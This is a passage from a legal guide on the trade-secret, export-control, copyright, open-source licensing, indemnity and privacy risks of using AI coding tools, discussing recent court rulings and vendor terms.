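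If a vendor's terms promise no confidentiality, sending it code might end the code's trade-secret protection, even if nobody at the vendor reads the code. Some commentators go further and compare sharing a trade secret with an AI service to posting it on the internet, according to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026).

Code in a prompt is less exposed than code on a public web page, because competitors cannot look up another company's prompts. Under the European definition of a trade secret, code in a single prompt probably remains secret, and the dispute would be about whether the company took reasonable steps to protect it. The American rule is harsher, since disclosure to one recipient without a duty of confidence can be enough to end protection.

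A stronger reply is that many business contracts create the duty of confidentiality that the *Monsanto* rule requires. Companies give trade secrets to auditors, manufacturers and cloud hosts under such contracts without losing protection. Promises of confidentiality also mattered in *Monsanto*. The law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets submitted in the six years before October 1978, so the company could expect it for those, but not for data it submitted later, when the law openly allowed disclosure.

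The same product may come with or without a promise of confidentiality. In Rutgers' *Prof. Hrdy Presents at Philadelphia Intellectual Property Law Association (PIPLA)* (2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy notes that ChatGPT's general terms do not promise users confidentiality, whereas the Enterprise contract binds both sides to it. Ropes & Gray likewise conclude that the same information may keep its trade-secret protection in a tool with contractual controls but lose it in an unrestricted public one.

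The analogy with cloud hosting works well if the vendor is allowed to use the code only to answer the customer's requests. It works less well if the vendor is also allowed to train on the code, because the vendor would then be using it for its own benefit, while a host normally stores files for the customer's benefit.

### What courts have said about AI services

In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the *Monsanto* rule to ChatGPT in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of taking AI "frameworks" she had developed with the chatbot. The court dismissed her trade-secret claim because she had voluntarily shared the frameworks with OpenAI and had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret. She replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output and were too unfair to enforce. These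 arguments failed because they did not show that the information was secret.

IPWatchdog calls the ruling in Trinidad's case the first to address the question directly. It applies directly to an inventor who develops an idea on a consumer account, but offers little guidance for a company with a negotiated contract. Trinidad identified no confidentiality agreement and mentioned in her own arguments that she had published her work online. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

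A month later, in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defence. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. He wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on his conversations and disclose them to third parties.

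Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy applies quite well to trade secrets. He relied on what the policy permitted and cited no evidence that Anthropic had trained on Heppner's reports or passed them on, so a company might be unable to save its trade-secret claim by showing that the vendor never used its rights. The rest of the ruling is a poor guide to trade secrets. Rakoff wrote that Heppner would have waived privilege by sharing his lawyers' information with Anthropic, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party", but a trade secret can survive disclosure to a third party that has agreed to keep it confidential.

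In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Colorado took a more generous view of privacy in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026). Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, had used AI to prepare his case. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell compared AI services with email, which also passes through other companies' systems, and held that using them did not automatically end the protection for his preparatory work. The ruling is of limited help to trade-secret owners, because a litigant usually loses protection for preparatory work only by making it substantially more likely that an opponent will see it, whereas under *Monsanto* disclosure to someone who is not an opponent can end trade-secret protection.

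In the other half of the ruling, which is more useful to companies, the judge amended the protective order, which restricts what each side may do with confidential documents, including those containing trade secrets. Although she believed that people can expect some privacy in AI chats, she prohibited anyone from putting these documents into an AI tool unless a contract barred the provider from training on them, limited disclosure to third parties, and let the user have them deleted. The user also had to keep written proof of these terms. She recognised that most free or cheap tools would not meet these conditions.

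Other courts have set different limits. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* cites a Minnesota order that bans putting confidential data into any generative AI platform, regardless of the platform's terms. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* describes a Kansas order that restricts publicly accessible tools even for non-confidential evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* notes that no binding precedent sets minimum requirements. Because these orders govern evidence in particular lawsuits, they show what judges consider prudent but do not define reasonable measures for protecting trade secrets.

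On 2 December 2026, a Kansas magistrate judge ruled that Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb was suing over a trademark, had broken a protective order by giving the coding agent Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but he conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report. The judge was interpreting the wording of that order, but a company that lets an agent open a folder might find it just as hard to argue that it disclosed nothing.

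In Britain, the Upper Tribunal went furthest in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where an immigration adviser had pasted client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT. The tribunal observed that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain", and contrasted this with "closed" tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

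The tribunal's remark misdescribes the technology. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* points out that the tools the tribunal called open-source are proprietary hosted services, and that typing something into one does not publish it. The product name alone also doesn't show whether inputs are confidential, since ChatGPT has business plans with confidentiality terms. The remark concerned lawyers' duties and would be a weak basis for finding that a company's code had become generally known, but a cautious company would still want to avoid arguing the point in court.

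### Three ways of using a tool

The table applies the American test to code that would otherwise qualify as a trade secret.

| Arrangement | Element that decides the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses a personal plan with training on | Reasonable measures by the employer | Protection is in serious doubt |
| The company has a business plan with a confidentiality clause and 30-day storage | Secrecy, which depends on the vendor's duty of confidence | Protection probably survives |
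| The company runs the model on its own servers | Reasonable measures inside the company | Protection survives if the company controls access |

The personal plan looks much like Trinidad's account, but an employer can argue that an engineer usually has no authority to give away its code, whereas Trinidad disclosed her own ideas. The law requires the owner to take reasonable measures, and a measure can be reasonable even if one employee ignores it. At Samsung, for instance, three semiconductor employees entered private information after the company had told staff not to. An employer would have a decent case if it had banned personal accounts and tried to enforce the ban, but a poor one if it knew about the accounts and did nothing.

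The employer should also notify the vendor quickly. Under US federal law, a person can be liable for using a trade secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. A vendor that receives code from an ordinary subscriber may not know that the subscriber owes such a duty. Telling the vendor before it trains on the code gives the employer a better claim against any later use, although the vendor would probably point to the permission that the engineer gave.

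Employees can also keep access to company information through a personal account after they leave. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes a Connecticut lawsuit against a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and kept access to the information after his employment ended. An engineer who leaves with months of code in a private chat history creates the same problem.

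A vendor storing code for 30 days under the business plan should not end trade-secret protection, since a cloud host may keep the same code for years. The company needs to check whether the confidentiality clause covers prompts and outputs, binds reviewers and outside suppliers, and lasts as long as the vendor holds any copy. Some vendors keep flagged prompts well beyond the usual period, so a clause that expires with the contract could leave those prompts unprotected.

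This plan might still fail the conditions in *Morgan*. The order bars a provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model", which seems to allow storage for safety checks. But it also requires deletion on request, and a vendor that keeps safety logs for a fixed 30 days may refuse to delete anything early. So a company could adequately protect its own trade secrets and still be unable to use the tool on documents covered by such an order.

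If the company runs the model itself, no vendor receives the code and the vendor's terms no longer matter. The company still has to control internal access to the code. If every contractor can ask the model about every repository, the company may struggle to show that it treated the fraud-detection code as secret. It must also make sure that the model runs locally. Tillman's files were on his own computer, but the agent that read them was tied to his ChatGPT account.

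### Code that belongs to someone else

A company that sends a vendor someone else's code may be sued. Under American law, a person misappropriates another's trade secret by disclosing it without consent if they knew they had acquired it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. A company can also breach a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) without revealing a trade secret, because an NDA may cover any information the parties have called confidential.

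An NDA can restrict these tools without mentioning AI. In *Morgan*, the original protective order prohibited disclosure in any fashion outside listed exceptions, and the judge thought that sending documents to an AI provider that stores them for its own purposes might already violate it. An NDA from 2015 with similar wording could have the same effect.

Suppose a consultancy uses a coding agent to repair a client's payment system. Under the consultancy's business subscription, the vendor promises the consultancy that it will keep the code confidential, but the client never agreed to this arrangement. Some NDAs let the consultancy share code with service providers that accept equivalent duties, while others allow only named employees to see it. Under the stricter kind, the consultancy needs the client's written consent, regardless of its contract with the vendor.

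Licensed source code raises a similar problem. A manufacturer's licence for a motor controller's code may let it modify the code only on its own premises, but an agent can send parts of that code to a vendor while working on something else in the same project. More than one company may then have a claim, because the American definition of an owner includes a licensee. WilmerHale reports a September 2026 ruling that let exclusive licensees pursue a claim even against the licensor, for disclosing the secret to a third party. That dispute concerned a business system, but the reasoning could apply to a software firm that grants an exclusive licence and then shares the code more widely than the licence allows.

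### Export-controlled technical data

Export-control law restricts who may receive certain technology and where it may go, even if the recipient has agreed to a confidentiality clause. In the United States, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data about weapons and other defence items, and the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology, including some source code that also has military uses. EU rules cover the electronic transfer of controlled software and technology to recipients outside the EU.

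Sending export-controlled code to a server abroad can count as an export, and so can revealing it to a foreign national inside the United States. A company might therefore need a government licence even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Companies can send most ordinary business software to most countries without a licence, so the requirement mainly affects firms in fields such as defence, aerospace and advanced chipmaking.

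Both sets of American regulations exempt some transfers of unclassified data that are encrypted from end to end, if no third party receives the means to decrypt them. The exemption can help a company store controlled files in the cloud, but it probably does not cover a cloud coding tool, because the vendor has to decrypt the prompt. The company has to know where the model runs and which of the vendor's staff could read a prompt, and to check again whenever a developer can switch to a different model. If the company runs the model on its own servers in the same country, it avoids the transfer abroad, but a foreign employee who asks that model about a guidance system may still receive data that the company cannot legally share with them.

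## Can a company safely ship and own the code a tool suggests?

A company can usually ship suggested code safely, but it may own less of that code than it expects. Few suggestions match an existing program closely enough to infringe copyright, and a company that finds such a match can normally rewrite the passage. Gaps in ownership are harder to fix afterwards. American copyright protects only human authorship, so a company that lets an agent write most of its code may be unable to stop a competitor from copying that code.

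### When a suggestion infringes copyright

Copyright protects how a programmer expresses an idea or method, not the idea or method itself. To decide whether one program infringes another, American courts usually set aside anything required by efficiency, hardware or common practice, along with anything in the public domain, and compare what is left. A loop that adds up a list of numbers has almost nothing left to compare. A 300-line routine for scheduling hospital shifts, with an unusual structure and its own way of breaking ties, may contain plenty of protected expression.

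No fixed number of lines is safe to copy. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over the Android operating system, a jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright by copying a nine-line function called rangeCheck. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to treat the copying as trivial, but the two companies had agreed to zero damages for that function.

A developer can infringe copyright without knowing it, because American law does not require intent. Someone who independently writes the same code has a defence, but it is unclear whether that defence applies when the original was in the model's training data and the developer never saw it. A court might treat the model's training as access to the code. A cautious company would assume that a court will do so, at least when the matching code is long and distinctive.

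Copyright is less of a concern when a suggestion does the same job as an existing function but is written differently, like the rewritten functions in Meeus and colleagues' experiments. The copyright owner would have to show that the suggestion still contained the original's detailed structure or other protected expression.

### What open-source licences require

Much of the public code that models learn from carries an open-source licence, which lets others use the code on certain conditions. The permissive MIT licence, for example, lets a company use code in a closed commercial product as long as it includes the copyright notice and the licence text. If a tool suggests a substantial part of that code without the notice, the company can breach the licence by shipping it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking such a condition can be copyright infringement as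 well as a breach of contract.

Copyleft licences require more, depending on how the company uses the program. The table shows the main duties when a program contains enough of someone else's code for copyright to apply.

| Licence of the copied code | The company runs the program internally | Customers use it over the internet | The company gives customers a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (permissive) | None | None | Include the notice and licence text |
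| Mozilla Public License 2.0 | None | None | Provide source for the files that contain the code |
| GPL version 3 | None | None | Provide source for the whole derived work under the GPL |
| AGPL version 3 | Offer source to staff who use a modified version over a network | Offer them the source of a modified version | Same as the GPL |

A bank that uses GPL code in its own fraud-detection system has no duty to publish the system, but a manufacturer that puts the same code in a washing machine may have to offer its source to buyers. Online services may have a similar duty, because the part of a web application that runs in the customer's browser is a copy sent to the customer.

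### Does one matching snippet open the whole product?

A single snippet of copyleft code does not automatically make the whole product open source, though many developers believe it does. The snippet may be too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect, in which case the licence conditions do not apply to it. If copyright does protect it, a company that ships it without meeting those conditions has no permission to use it, and the owner can sue for infringement.

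The company can respond by rewriting the passage, buying a separate licence from the owner, or releasing the derived work under the original licence's terms. It will nearly always prefer to rewrite a snippet. Version 3 of the GPL restores a company's rights after a first breach if it fixes the breach within 30 days of receiving the owner's notice.

Removing infringing code does not undo earlier infringement, and the copyright owner may still seek damages for the copies already sold. A court order to stop shipping could also hurt a company whose product runs on devices it cannot easily update.

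An owner, or even a customer, might also ask a court to enforce the licence as a contract and order the company to hand over source code. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, demanded this in its 2021 suit against the television maker Vizio. That suit concerned whole programs under copyleft licences, such as the Linux kernel, which are a much stronger basis for such an order than a few lines in an otherwise original product.

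### How often do suggestions match existing code?

In 2021, before selling Copilot to the public, GitHub published an early measurement of how often the tool repeated its training data. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, GitHub employee Albert Ziegler examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to about 300 GitHub staff. An automatic search found 473 that overlapped significantly with the training data. After manually removing near-duplicates and unremarkable matches, such as standard lists, Ziegler counted 41 cases of recitation, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool.

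At that rate, a company with 200 developers would see about 20 recitations a week. Most would probably be harmless, because the recited passages tended to be widely copied code. All 41 appeared in at least ten different files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Copilot has changed its models many times and writes much longer pieces of code.

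Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested models' licence compliance with a benchmark called *LiCoEval*. They worked out how similar two pieces of code must be to make independent creation implausible, then asked 14 models to write functions that already existed in open-source projects. When the result was strikingly similar to the original, they checked whether the model could name the right licence. Even the best-performing models produced strikingly similar code in 0.88–2.01% of cases. Most models could not give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code.

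These rates are roughly a hundred times Ziegler's 0.009%, but the two studies used different methods, so the gap doesn't show that models became that much worse. Ziegler counted everything Copilot suggested during ordinary work, including many short lines, while Xu and colleagues asked for complete functions and started from code that was already public. A company's rate should depend on how much of its work resembles existing open-source projects.

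In *On the possibility of breaking copyleft licenses when reusing code generated by ChatGPT* (2025), Colombo, Mariani and colleagues had ChatGPT generate more than 70,000 versions of methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code). ChatGPT was more likely to reproduce copyleft code when the prompt contained more context, and less likely at a higher temperature, which makes its output more random. Agents send plenty of context, but most of it comes from the company's own project, so the effect of context may matter most to firms that modify open-source projects.

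All these researchers measured textual similarity, without a court ruling on whether any match was infringement. Many of the matches would presumably not count as protected expression, so a match rate is likely to overestimate legal exposure. It can also miss copied program structure, although courts would find that harder to judge too.

### Doe v. GitHub

On 16 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided one part of *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the best-known lawsuit over code suggestions. Anonymous programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that Copilot and Codex could reproduce their open-source code without their names, copyright notices or licence terms. The trial judge dismissed most of their claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

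The appeal concerned section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to remove "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice, under certain conditions. The section is attractive to claimants because they can seek damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without first registering their copyright. If courts had applied it to every unattributed match from a tool with millions of users, the total damages could have been enormous.

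The programmers won on standing, the right to bring a claim. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their own code almost word for word, and the court accepted that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The court was taking the allegations as true at this stage, so it did not find that Copilot had harmed anyone.

The plaintiffs lost on the "output" theory. Judge Eric Miller wrote that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. Deleting the author's name from a copied file counts as removal, but writing a similar file from scratch does not, because the new file never had the name. Similarity alone is not enough for a claim.

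The programmers also had an "input" theory about the code that went into the models. The judges declined to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. Two breach-of-contract claims were not part of the appeal and remain in the case.

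Two organisations that had filed briefs supporting the defendants celebrated the ruling. Mullin (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a big win for programmers and internet users. The full title of *Doe v. Github* (2026), published by the technology trade group CCIA, credits the court with saving AI training.

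CCIA's title overstates the ruling, because the judges did not decide whether training on public code is lawful. Nor did they decide whether a copied suggestion is ordinary copyright infringement, because the programmers had not brought that claim. CCIA acknowledges that AI-written code can still lead to liability and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. A developer who sees a licence notice in a suggestion and deletes it would be in a much worse position than the defendants were in this case.

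### What American courts have still to settle

Other courts have begun to address training and output directly, though not yet for code. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* reports that in December 2025 a New York judge let some claims against OpenAI continue, over infringing output and the intentional removal of copyright information. The judge decided only that the claims were strong enough to survive an early motion.

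The central issue in lawsuits over AI training is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, two California judges accepted this defence for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, although Anthropic still faced claims over its library of pirated copies. In 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected the defence from Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had trained a legal search tool on editorial summaries from its competitor Westlaw.

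Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges expressly said this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect claimants to test the reasoning against generative models. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. A coding model at least differs from Ross's product in that it does not usually compete with the project whose code it learned from.

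A dispute over song lyrics could matter more to companies that use coding tools. Music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying 499 lyrics in training and in Claude's output. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the GitHub ruling a day after it appeared. Anthropic also argued that any lyrics in the output result from users' actions, not its own. The court had not decided any of this when it scheduled a hearing for 21 October.

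If that argument succeeds, it may protect vendors but leave their customers open to lawsuits, because the person who typed the prompt would be the one who made the copy. For code, that person is normally an employee, and the employer is usually liable for what employees copy at work.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court ruled the other way on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court granted most of GEMA's claims, including those for damages and an injunction, but dismissed a claim that wrongly attributing altered lyrics had violated personality rights.

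The court found two kinds of copying. The first was inside the model, where the stored numbers count as a reproduction if the model has memorised a text and a simple prompt can bring it out, even though nobody can read the lyrics in them directly. The second occurred when ChatGPT showed the lyrics to a user, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). The judges held OpenAI responsible for that output, not the users who typed simple prompts.

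European law has an exception for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, Meese (2025) explains that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data but not to training the model itself.

For code, this reasoning could reach further than the American ruling. In *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. If the same reasoning applied to software, a German company that ran an open-weight model on its own servers might be storing infringing copies of whatever the model had memorised, even if its developers never saw them. Running the model locally helps with confidentiality but would increase this copyright risk.

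Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* warns that copyright owners can also seek injunctions and damages from companies that use AI systems. The firm advises these companies to make sure the developers of their tools trained them legally, but this is difficult because customers cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the ruling stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the exception for data mining. The case was also about famous lyrics and may have little bearing on ordinary code, much less of which is protected expression. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Companies in Germany have reason to follow it, but stopping the use of coding tools because of the first judgment would be premature.

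### What the public-code filter catches

According to GitHub's documentation, the public-code filter compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, in stretches of about 150 characters, with an index of public code on GitHub. If it finds a match or near match, Copilot hides the suggestion in "Block" mode. In the other mode, it shows the suggestion and links to the repositories and licences it found.

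Blocking is simpler, but it removes code that the company could have used by adding a notice. Labelling lets the company keep that option, provided developers read the labels and follow the licences. The label can also be wrong. If someone has copied GPL code into a repository and marked the whole repository as MIT, a developer who follows the MIT licence still has no permission from the real author.

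The filter does not search code on other hosts, and GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. The filter may also miss a copied function with new variable names and a different order of statements, although code that differs this much is less likely to infringe copyright. As a second check, a company can scan each release of code that it sells or ships in devices for open-source matches. The scan also catches open-source code that developers pasted in themselves.

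Terms.Law's *Can a Copilot suggestion put GPL code into my proprietary project?*, an automated reading of GitHub's terms, recommends using both the filter and release scans. It also notes that turning on the filter does not by itself entitle anyone to legal protection from GitHub. A developer on a personal plan who blocks every match may still have to pay for their own lawyer.

### What vendors promise to pay for

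An indemnity shifts part of the legal risk to the vendor, which promises to defend the customer against certain claims and pay the resulting costs. Microsoft made such a promise for Copilot in September 2023. It covered copyright, patent, trademark and trade secret claims, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Announces Copilot Copyright Commitment to Address IP Infringement Concerns* (2023). Microsoft said it would pay any judgment or settlement if the customer had used its guardrails and content filters.

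Vendors' promises now differ a good deal. Le Fil IA's *Agents de codage IA en entreprise* (2026), an automated French summary of a September comparison by the technology site MarkTechPost, covers the first four vendors below. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on their standard commercial terms published in 2025, and a negotiated contract may differ.

| Vendor | Does it cover suggested code? | Financial cap | Conditions and edited code |
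|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft: Copilot Business, Enterprise | Yes | None | Unmodified code only |
| AWS: Kiro's paid plans | Yes, for copyright claims | None | Customer keeps safety filters on and supplies no infringing input |
| Cursor: business agreement | Yes, for "Suggestions" | The usual cap of 12 months' fees does not apply | Edited code may no longer count as a "Suggestion" |
| Cognition: Devin | No | Twice the annual fees (Enterprise); the higher of six months' fees or $100 (Pro, Max, Teams) | Generated code counts as the customer's own data |
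| Anthropic: commercial terms | Yes | Set by the contract's liability clause | Excludes claims that arise from the customer's edits or from combining the code with other material |
| OpenAI: API, ChatGPT Enterprise | Yes | Set by the contract's liability clause | Excludes modified or combined output, and cases where the customer ignored filters or citations |

Cognition also sells Devin Desktop, which was called Windsurf until June 2026, under the same conditions. A customer who chose Windsurf for its editor may not realise that the contract does not cover generated code. Cognition's Enterprise customers may be able to negotiate better terms in an order form, which can override the standard agreement.

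Excluding edited code is a serious weakness, because developers normally edit what they accept. Le Fil IA makes this point about Copilot. It applies even more strongly to OpenAI's exclusion of output that the customer has combined with other products, because hardly any program consists of one vendor's output alone. Wording such as Anthropic's is better for the customer if it excludes only claims that the edit caused. For example, a customer who renamed a variable in a copied function could argue that the promise still applies, because the renaming did not cause the copying.

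A customer can ask the vendor to cover edited code to the extent that the original suggestion already infringed. The customer would then need evidence of what the tool suggested, and with zero data retention (ZDR) it cannot expect the vendor to have kept a copy. It might save suggestions for important products in its own logs, which would then need the same protection as the code.

Even a generous vendor indemnity mainly covers legal costs and payments to the claimant. The company using the tool may still have to rewrite the code and delay a release. It also has to answer to its own customers, who normally cannot rely on the vendor's indemnity.

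### Does GitHub still require the filter?

The sources disagree about whether Copilot customers must use the filter to qualify for the indemnity. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, as it stood on 26 April 2026, required them to set the filter to "Block" or, in labelling mode, to comply with the licences the tool cited. Customers asking for a defence also had to show that they had met the requirements. But Le Fil IA reports that Microsoft dropped the filter condition on 3 April.

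The number of contracts may explain part of the confusion. GitHub's *Customer Terms* applies the GitHub Generative AI Services Terms to customers who license its AI services directly. These terms replaced the older Copilot terms for new subscriptions and renewals from 5 March 2026, according to the notice quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Copilot Product Terms*. Customers who buy through Microsoft have a Microsoft agreement instead. Two companies could therefore have been using the same product in April under different conditions. Microsoft may also have changed its contract without updating the separate page of requirements.

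The Microsoft page is the stronger evidence for April because Microsoft would have to pay. Le Fil IA's summary is a machine-written account of another site's reading, published without human review, though it could still be right about the contract. Until a customer finds the change in its own agreement, it would be sensible to treat the filter as required and leave it on "Block". This satisfies either version and disrupts developers little, because few suggestions match.

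### Who owns the code?

Vendors' contracts usually let the customer keep whatever the tool produces. According to ConductAtlas, GitHub's older terms stated that "GitHub does not own Suggestions" and made customers responsible for the suggestions they used. Microsoft likewise claims no intellectual property rights in Copilot's output. But a vendor can only give up or transfer rights that exist. If no human wrote a passage of code, US copyright law may not give anyone the right to stop others from copying it.

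The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Because Thaler's application claimed no human contribution, the ruling does not establish how much a software company's developers must contribute for code to qualify for copyright.

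The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025) that using AI as an aid does not remove copyright protection from a person's own work. Protection can also cover human writing that remains visible in the output, creative changes to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of its parts. The Office found that even detailed prompts were not enough on their own to make the output protectable with the technology then available, because they gave the user too little control over how the model expressed the idea. The Office decides case by case, and courts may disagree with it.

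If a developer asks an agent to build an invoicing service and accepts the result after checking that it works, copyright probably does not protect most of the code, because it covers neither the developer's idea nor the testing. If a developer instead designs the program's structure, writes its core by hand, and uses inline completion for routine lines, the program as a whole should qualify for protection, although the copyright would not extend to every completed line.

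The law is uncertain between these two cases. A developer may spend a week directing an agent through 200 rounds of criticism and revision, but American copyright protects creative expression rather than effort. The Copyright Office has taken the view that revising prompts does not fundamentally change the analysis. If the developer also rewrites parts of the code, the company has a much better claim to those parts.

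British law offers more protection on paper. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. The government has consulted on abolishing this rule, so it is a weak basis for owning code in a product that a company expects to sell for decades.

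### Enforcing a claim against a copier

An American company generally has to register its program before it can sue for copyright infringement. The Copyright Office's 2023 guidance requires applicants to identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. A company that knowingly conceals such material risks losing its registration, perhaps during the lawsuit itself.

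Copyright registration does not determine which parts of a program a competitor may copy. The owner could lose, even with a valid copyright in the rest of the program, if the competitor took only a module that an AI agent had written. If the competitor took the whole program, the owner could rely on the human-written parts and on a creative arrangement of the whole.

A company needs records of who wrote what. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects, and relying more on trade secrets, which do not need a human author. Design notes and drafts can show creative decisions that aren't visible in the finished code.

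The project's Git history also helps support a company's copyright claim, but it can weaken the claim too. A competitor could use commits that name Claude as co-author to argue that a machine wrote the program. The label doesn't show how much the agent contributed, and may appear on a commit even if the agent changed only two lines. Removing the labels to strengthen the claim would create a worse problem if the company's application to the Copyright Office then misdescribed the work.

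Copyleft projects have the same difficulty. A licence that relies on copyright cannot force a competitor to share changes to code that nobody owns. If agents wrote most of an open-source project, others might therefore be able to use its code in closed products, whatever its licence requires.

### Warranties in a company sale

These uncertainties become expensive when someone buys a software company. The seller usually gives warranties, which are contractual promises that make it liable if they are false. It might warrant that it owns all the intellectual property in its software, that the software infringes nobody's rights, and that no open-source licence requires it to release its source code.

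A seller whose agents wrote half the product may be unable to give the first promise truthfully. It could more accurately state that the company owns whatever rights exist in the software, that no employee, contractor or vendor has a competing claim, and that the seller has disclosed which important parts are mainly AI-written. The buyer can then decide what those parts are worth. It may pay full price for a service whose customers stay because of its data and support, but less for a program whose whole value lies in code that a rival could lawfully copy.

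Infringement warranties are easier to deal with because the buyer can test for some of the risk by scanning the code for open-source matches before the sale. It can then make the seller replace any serious matches. Sellers often limit this warranty to what they know, which is reasonable for suggestions whose origin nobody can trace, but the buyer will probably resist if the seller never switched on the filter. The parties might also hold back part of the price for a year or two to cover later claims.

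The buyer also needs to know which plans the developers used. Personal plans usually include no indemnity, and a business plan's indemnity may not transfer to a buyer that acquires only the software and not the company that signed the contract. The seller can ask the vendor to consent to a transfer before the sale, while the seller still has a subscription to renew and so has some influence.

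## What does privacy law require?

European privacy law allows a company to use a cloud coding tool on files that contain personal data if it has a suitable contract with the vendor, a lawful way to send the data abroad and, for riskier uses, a written risk analysis. The vendor's business plans usually include the contract, but its personal plans do not. If a developer pastes customer records into a personal plan, the employer may have to report this to a regulator within three days.

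The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The UK kept a very similar version when it left the EU.

### Personal data in development work

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person. A customer number or an IP address can count, even without a name.

| Material | Personal data it may contain |
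|---|---|
| Test data | Real names and addresses, if someone copied them from the live system |
| Database dump (a copy of a database's contents) | Every customer's record, perhaps with health or payment details |
| Error log | Email and IP addresses, and what the customer was doing when the program failed |
| Comments in code | The name of a colleague, or of the customer who reported a bug |
| Commit history | The name, email address and working hours of everyone who changed the code |
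| The tool's own records | What each developer asked, and when |

Using invented test data solves much of this problem. Commit history is harder to clean, because Git computes each commit's identifier partly from the one before it. Removing a former employee's name from an old commit therefore changes every later identifier, and the name remains in other people's copies.

Some companies pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes. This lowers the risk, but the data remains personal for anyone who can reasonably link the codes back to people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus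 negotiating stance*. The European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two must then negotiate, and the current rules apply until they finish.

### Controllers, processors and the contract

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. On a typical business plan, the employer is the controller for its customers' data, the tool's vendor is the processor, and the model provider and cloud host are sub-processors. A software house that works on a client's database is usually a processor itself. It then needs the client's authorisation before it lets a coding tool read the data.

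Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that describes the processing, including its purpose, its duration and the kinds of data and people involved. The contract must also oblige the processor to:

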